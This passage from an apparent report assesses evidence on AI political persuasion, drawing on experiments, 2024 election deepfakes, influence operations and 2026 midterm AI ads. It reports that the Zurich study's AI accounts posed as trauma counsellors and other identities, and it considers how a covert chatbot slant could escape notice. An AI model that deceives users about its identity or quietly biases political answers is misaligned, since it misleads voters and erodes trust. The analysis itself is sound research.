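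Even an effect of 1 percentage point would matter if it were real, since it would mean a million people among 100 million users. Unlike the figures from survey experiments, this one is an average over people who were free to talk about whatever they liked, so it already accounts for exposure. But Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, whereas a company with a political goal would want to move everyone in the same direction. If half its users already agreed with it and didn't change their views, the overall shift would be about half a point.

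The experiment also leaves out voters who start the conversation themselves by asking a chatbot for political advice. A biased answer to a direct question about two candidates would be closer to Kalla's open conversation than to his covert one, except that the user wouldn't know the answer was biased. The experiment also doesn't cover a chatbot that promotes a whole outlook across many topics, or one that a user has confided in for years.

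### The Reddit experiment

The main evidence on the other side comes from a University of Zurich study that should not have been run the way it was. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users can award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their mind. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) covers 1,532 of the AI comments, which Reddit later allowed the forum's moderators to release. The publicly reported totals range from 6 to 12 deltas per account.

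Some unpaid people, on a site they had chosen to visit, publicly credited an AI with changing their minds. They didn't know that it was an AI, or that another model had inferred their age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their posting history so that some of the replies could be tailored to them. In 43% of the comments, the AI claimed an identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a traumatic experience. The researchers had told at least some of the models to disregard the ethical implications.

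No one on the forum had consented to the experiment. The researchers told the moderators only after it was over, and the moderators told users in April 2025. Reddit banned the researchers' accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The principal investigator received a formal warning, and the preprint reporting the results is no longer public.

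Deltas are also a poor measure of public opinion. People come to this forum to hear counterarguments, so they are an unusually receptive audience. A delta can mean a complete reversal or a polite concession on one point, and it doesn't show what the person thinks a month later. Deltas also leave out everyone who read a comment and was unmoved. Many of the opinions weren't political, including one about the seasoning on Costco's chicken.

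The Reddit results don't really contradict Kalla's. The Reddit AI hid its identity but argued openly with people who had asked for an argument, whereas Kalla's chatbot hid the fact that it was arguing. Together with Chen and colleagues' finding that the AI label made no difference, this suggests that hiding the AI's identity matters less than whether people are willing to argue, and only a small part of any electorate is willing.

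### Changing minds and changing behaviour

The calculations so far cover only changes in opinion. A campaign usually wants people to do something, and an AI that is good at changing opinions may not be the best at getting people to act.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, in which AI models encouraged people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant going to a separate website, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. After a conversation of about seven minutes, the share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher than in a control group in the first experiment and 19.7 points higher in the second. In the first experiment, people also gave the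 organisation an average of 8 pence more from a bonus.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Telling the AI to supply information about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies at increasing support for a petition, but the worst at getting people to sign it. It raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the AI combine all the techniques.

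These correlations are very imprecise because they rest on only 15 and 8 data points. The first is compatible with anything from about −0.5 to 0.55, so a moderate link between the two effects could easily have gone undetected. All eight strategies also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, which makes any correlation harder to detect. The correlations compare versions of the AI rather than individuals, so they don't show that the people who signed were different from those who changed their minds.

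An exploratory analysis suggests that opinions moved mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. This matches the political distinction between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters, so a ranking of AI systems by how far they shift opinion may be a poor guide to which would be most useful to a campaign.

These participants were also paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main bottleneck may be getting people to engage rather than finding the right technique. But a low reply rate matters less for this kind of campaign. If the 10,000 people who replied in Wisconsin had been asked to sign a petition and had reacted as the UK participants did, they would have added about 1,300 to 2,000 signatures. The same number of replies would have shifted average opinion by 0.12 points among everyone texted.

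## What do elections and influence operations since 2024 show?

If AI campaigns shift average opinion by about a tenth of a point, as the reply rate in Wisconsin implies, the shift will not be visible in election results, and so far none has been. But the results would look much the same if AI persuasion had no effect outside experiments, or if it worked in places where nobody was measuring.

### The 2024 elections

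Forecasts for 2024 were dire. That January, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk and said AI was amplifying them. *The AI Election Panic*, published by Tech Policy Press, reported that 40% of European voters feared the misuse of AI in elections. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, audio or video) of politicians to an atomic bomb.

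In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan compared the forecasts with what happened. They had argued in 2023 that the real obstacle to disinformation was distribution. They took every case in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in 2024 elections worldwide and judged whether someone had intended to deceive. In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no such intent. For instance, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to read typed messages to voters. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, four of them financial scams, they estimated that making something similar without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

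Many fakes involved no AI. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a video of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict victory for Narendra Modi. The News Literacy Project, which documented misinformation about the US election, found "cheap fakes" like this seven times as often as AI content. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* puts AI content at about 1% of everything flagged as misleading on social media. That share is probably lower because the total includes ordinary false statements.

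All these counts include only what somebody noticed, and they count a video with 50 views the same as one with 5 million. The lists also vary. The German Marshall Fund's list of election deepfakes, which started in September 2023, has 133 entries. One video that *WIRED* listed as AI turned out to feature a hired actor.

A count of deceptions also leaves out honest persuasion. In Indonesia, Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, campaigned with likeable AI-generated cartoons of himself and became president. The cartoons were plainly not photographs, but if they softened his image, AI helped to change opinions. Kapoor and Narayanan respond that such cartoons would cost very little with or without AI. That is a good reason to think AI was unnecessary, but it doesn't show whether the cartoons changed opinions.

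Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that more misinformation need not mean more persuasion, because the people who seek it out mostly agree with it already. This is compatible with Lin and colleagues' finding that chatbots moved a candidate's opponents more than supporters. Participants in that study had agreed to have the conversation, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan argue that opponents rarely seek one out.

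Tech Policy Press reports that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results. Such evidence would be hard to get even in the best-known case, in which up to 20,000 voters received a call before the New Hampshire primary from an AI clone of Joe Biden's voice telling them not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission fined the man responsible $6 million.

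It remains unclear how many people stayed at home because of the call. To estimate that number, a researcher would have to compare turnout among the people called with turnout among similar people who received no call. Even with 20,000 people in each group, and about half of them voting, the comparison would have a margin of error of about ±1 percentage point, so it could miss the loss of nearly 200 votes.

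*Don't Panic Yet*, another Knight First Amendment Institute publication, argues that alarm about AI's influence on elections could itself reduce people's trust in democracy and their satisfaction with it.

### Influence operations and the Breakout Scale

OpenAI can see what the operators of covert campaigns ask ChatGPT to write, which election databases can't show. Since 2024 it has published reports on operations from countries including Russia, China and Iran. Its first report rated the operations it covered on the Breakout Scale, which the disinformation researcher Ben Nimmo designed in 2020 to compare how far operations spread.

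| Category | Spread of the operation |
|---|---|
| 1 | Stays within one community on one platform |
| 2 | Reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading further |
| 3 | Reaches several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media outside the platforms repeat its claims |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it |
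| 6 | Leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* similarly found few signs that people shared such content widely.

The scale measures reach, which is only one part of influence. The crude Pentagon image of 2023 would probably have scored higher than any of these five operations, even though the fire department soon debunked it. An operation that drew 500 undecided voters into long private conversations would score a 1, but it might change more minds than a video that millions of people saw and laughed at.

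The low scores also come from OpenAI itself and cover only operations it caught. Once OpenAI closes their accounts, operators lose the tool and may have less time to find an audience. Its investigators can't see a campaign that runs entirely on another company's model, or on an open model on the operator's own computers. Skilled operators have good reason to use those models instead, so the published cases may overrepresent careless operators.

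Tadepalli cites a more recent case, in which the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the US should let the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that a slogan from an unknown account has ever changed anyone's mind. He may well be right about single posts, but hundreds of accounts could make a fringe view look common, and nobody has measured whether these accounts did.

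### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns spent only about $50,000 on AI-generated or AI-enhanced ads in the 2024 US elections, according to an estimate by the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, cited in Shuham (2026), *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*. The project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) identified at least 164 such ads by early September 2026, and its *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) put spending on AI ads at $137 million by mid-October. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports a later count of $187 million. Tadepalli notes that this is a minimum and that the true total is probably higher.

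Deck attributes 90% of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups, while Tadepalli attributes about 90% of the spending to Republicans. The October figures fit Tadepalli's claim better. Republican-affiliated sponsors accounted for 88% of the spending (EconoTimes, *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms*, 2026) but about 80% of the ads (Amos, *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising*, 2026).

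Most of the total presumably paid for airtime and online placement, which cost the same however an ad is made, so it is a poor measure of what AI persuasion costs. The total also includes ads that were only enhanced with AI, so a single artificial backdrop may be enough for an ad's entire budget to be counted.

Campaigns paid for an audience, though, so a lack of exposure can't explain a weak result the way it can for text messages. At $50 per thousand views, the price practitioners gave Chen and colleagues, $187 million would buy about 3.7 billion views, or about 14 for every American adult. But AI ads are fixed messages that viewers can't argue with, so they can't test conversation, the format in which AI has done best compared with people.

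Many of the ads weren't meant to fool anyone. Amos describes ads showing Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, as Batman and Steve Hilton, who ran unsuccessfully for governor of California, as a gladiator. Others were harder to recognise as AI. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure.

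James Talarico, the Democrat who won the Senate race in Texas, was among the most deepfaked politicians of the year. Shuham reports that Democrats largely avoided AI ads and tried to use the Republicans' AI ads against them. One of Talarico's own ads was labeled "Made by humans, not AI", and in another he walked past television sets showing the attacks on him and denied them.

Republican strategists said after their party's heavy losses that campaigns were still learning to use AI in ads and had much left to try, according to *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). Tadepalli writes that the campaigns acknowledged the ads had not been very effective. These are judgments by people explaining a defeat. Talarico's victory also doesn't show whether the deepfakes worked, because nobody knows what his margin would have been without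 them.

Some evidence suggests that viewers dislike AI-made ads. Greenwood (2026), in *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds*, reports that consumers were more likely to prefer ads made by people. But preferences don't show which ads persuade, since voters can dislike an attack ad and still remember the accusation. A campaign could learn more by randomly assigning areas to see an AI-made version of an ad, a human-made version, or neither, and then polling all of them.

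### Voters who ask chatbots for advice

Far more people consulted AI on their own initiative than replied to campaign texts. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 21% of US adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. That is more than 20 times the reply rate in Wisconsin, although some who planned to use AI presumably never did.

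NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He gave it his political principles and asked how the candidates compared. The chatbot told him it shouldn't try to manipulate his views or tell him how to vote. Other voters used chatbots for minor races that get little news coverage. People are likely to know least about those races, and the experiments found larger effects where opinions were less settled.

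Suppose, for illustration, that every chatbot had favoured the same party and moved each of these people by 2.5 points, the middle of the range that Lin and colleagues found for US presidential candidates. The average shift among all adults would be 0.21 × 2.5, or about 0.5 points. That is over four times the Wisconsin estimate, even though the assumed effect on each person is about a fifth as large.

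Outsiders can't easily check whether chatbots consistently lean towards one side. OpenAI says it monitors its models for bias to keep ChatGPT's answers politically neutral. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that AI companies don't disclose how they train their commercial models or how the models choose sources. He is also concerned that a chatbot may pick out facts that suit the user's existing leanings, leaving the user more confident but no better informed. If that happened equally on both sides, average opinion would stay the same while voters moved further apart, and a study that measured only the average would miss the change.

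Chatbots can also affect an election without changing anyone's opinion, by giving voters wrong information about how to vote. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version. Someone who goes to the wrong polling place may lose their vote, but the test measured only the chatbots' answers, and it is unknown how many voters acted on the bad ones.

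### Why is there no visible effect?

Tadepalli, who draws the strongest conclusion from this record, reasons that if AI messages had changed minds, the results should have swung late towards the side that sent most of them, and the polls would have missed part of the swing. Republicans did most of the AI ad spending, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points.

This is evidence against a very large effect. For AI ads to have produced a late swing of five points to the Republicans, something else would have had to push the results nine points the other way. But it is weak evidence against an effect of half a point, because polls are often off by several points for reasons unrelated to AI, such as who answers them and who turns out to vote. The timing also weakens Tadepalli's argument. Campaigns had already spent $137 million on the ads by mid-October, so any opinions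 that changed early would already have shown up in the final polls and would not have made them wrong.

A national result also has no control group like the people who read about beekeeping in the invented tram study. Republicans might have lost by more without the ads. Or the ads might have backfired, as Democrats hoped, in which case AI would have shifted opinion against the people paying for it.

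Tadepalli's explanation for the gap is more convincing than his evidence from the polls. Participants in experiments volunteer their attention and treat the AI as a trusted source, whereas a canvasser has to win people's attention first. The low reply rates to campaign texts (1.7% in the campaign he cites) fit this explanation well. He also wants to use persuasion to test whether AI's progress on easily checked tasks carries over to vaguer ones. That test works only if winning attention is part of the skill, because an unanswered text is little evidence of how well the AI argues.

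The two other assessments differ on this point. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes getting people's attention from persuading them. Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, accepts the experimental results and considers persuasiveness the easy part. He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and changing an established view is harder, so he expects bottlenecks to limit AI systems for the foreseeable future.

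Simon cites Chen and colleagues' main cost comparison, in which AI was cheaper than traditional methods, as a sign that persuasion has become cheap. If the comparison uses the median expert's estimate for ads instead, traditional methods are cheaper, which supports his point about attention better than the comparison he chose. His argument is weakest for people who open a chatbot themselves to ask about their ballot, because they are already attentive.

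*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, uses a much wider definition. It includes capturing attention, building relationships, shaping what whole groups believe, and deception, which Simon classes as manipulation. By this definition, Linch places current AI somewhere between the median human and the median professional, such as a salesperson or diplomat at work. This is compatible with AI beating champion debaters in a short text chat, because most professionals also have to find an audience and keep it.

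Linch gives more weight to a general impression of real-world effects than to the experiments, but also suspects that experiments understate what the models can do. In an OpenAI test based on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. In the University of Zurich's covert experiment on the forum itself, accounts run with GPT-4o reached the 98th percentile of real users. Linch notes that the AI lied easily there, for example by posing as a trauma counsellor, and that a real manipulator would do the same.

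The two percentiles measure different things, since contractors judged the quality of arguments and forum users gave credit for changed minds. The Zurich system also tailored some of its replies, so we can't tell from the gap how much lying contributed. Linch is still right that ethical rules keep researchers from testing some of the methods a manipulator would try first. But the low overall rating has the same weakness as Tadepalli's argument. It is an impression based on visible effects, which depend on how many people listened as well as on how good the AI was.

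### What would go unnoticed

Covert manipulation succeeds by staying hidden, so a short list of known cases is weak evidence that few exist. Even on r/ChangeMyView, where members routinely scrutinize arguments, the moderators learned of the Zurich experiment because the researchers told them. If an intelligence agency had run it, AI incident databases might still have no record of it.

Only so much could stay hidden this way. A campaign that shifted a whole country by several points would probably have to reach millions of people, any of whom might notice something odd, and polls would show the change even if nobody could explain it. A manipulator would be safer targeting a smaller group, such as voters in a party primary or a few thousand undecided voters in one district. A slant in a popular chatbot's answers could also reach millions without drawing attention, because each user sees only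 their own conversations. The best evidence of such a slant would be in the chat logs, which the companies hold.
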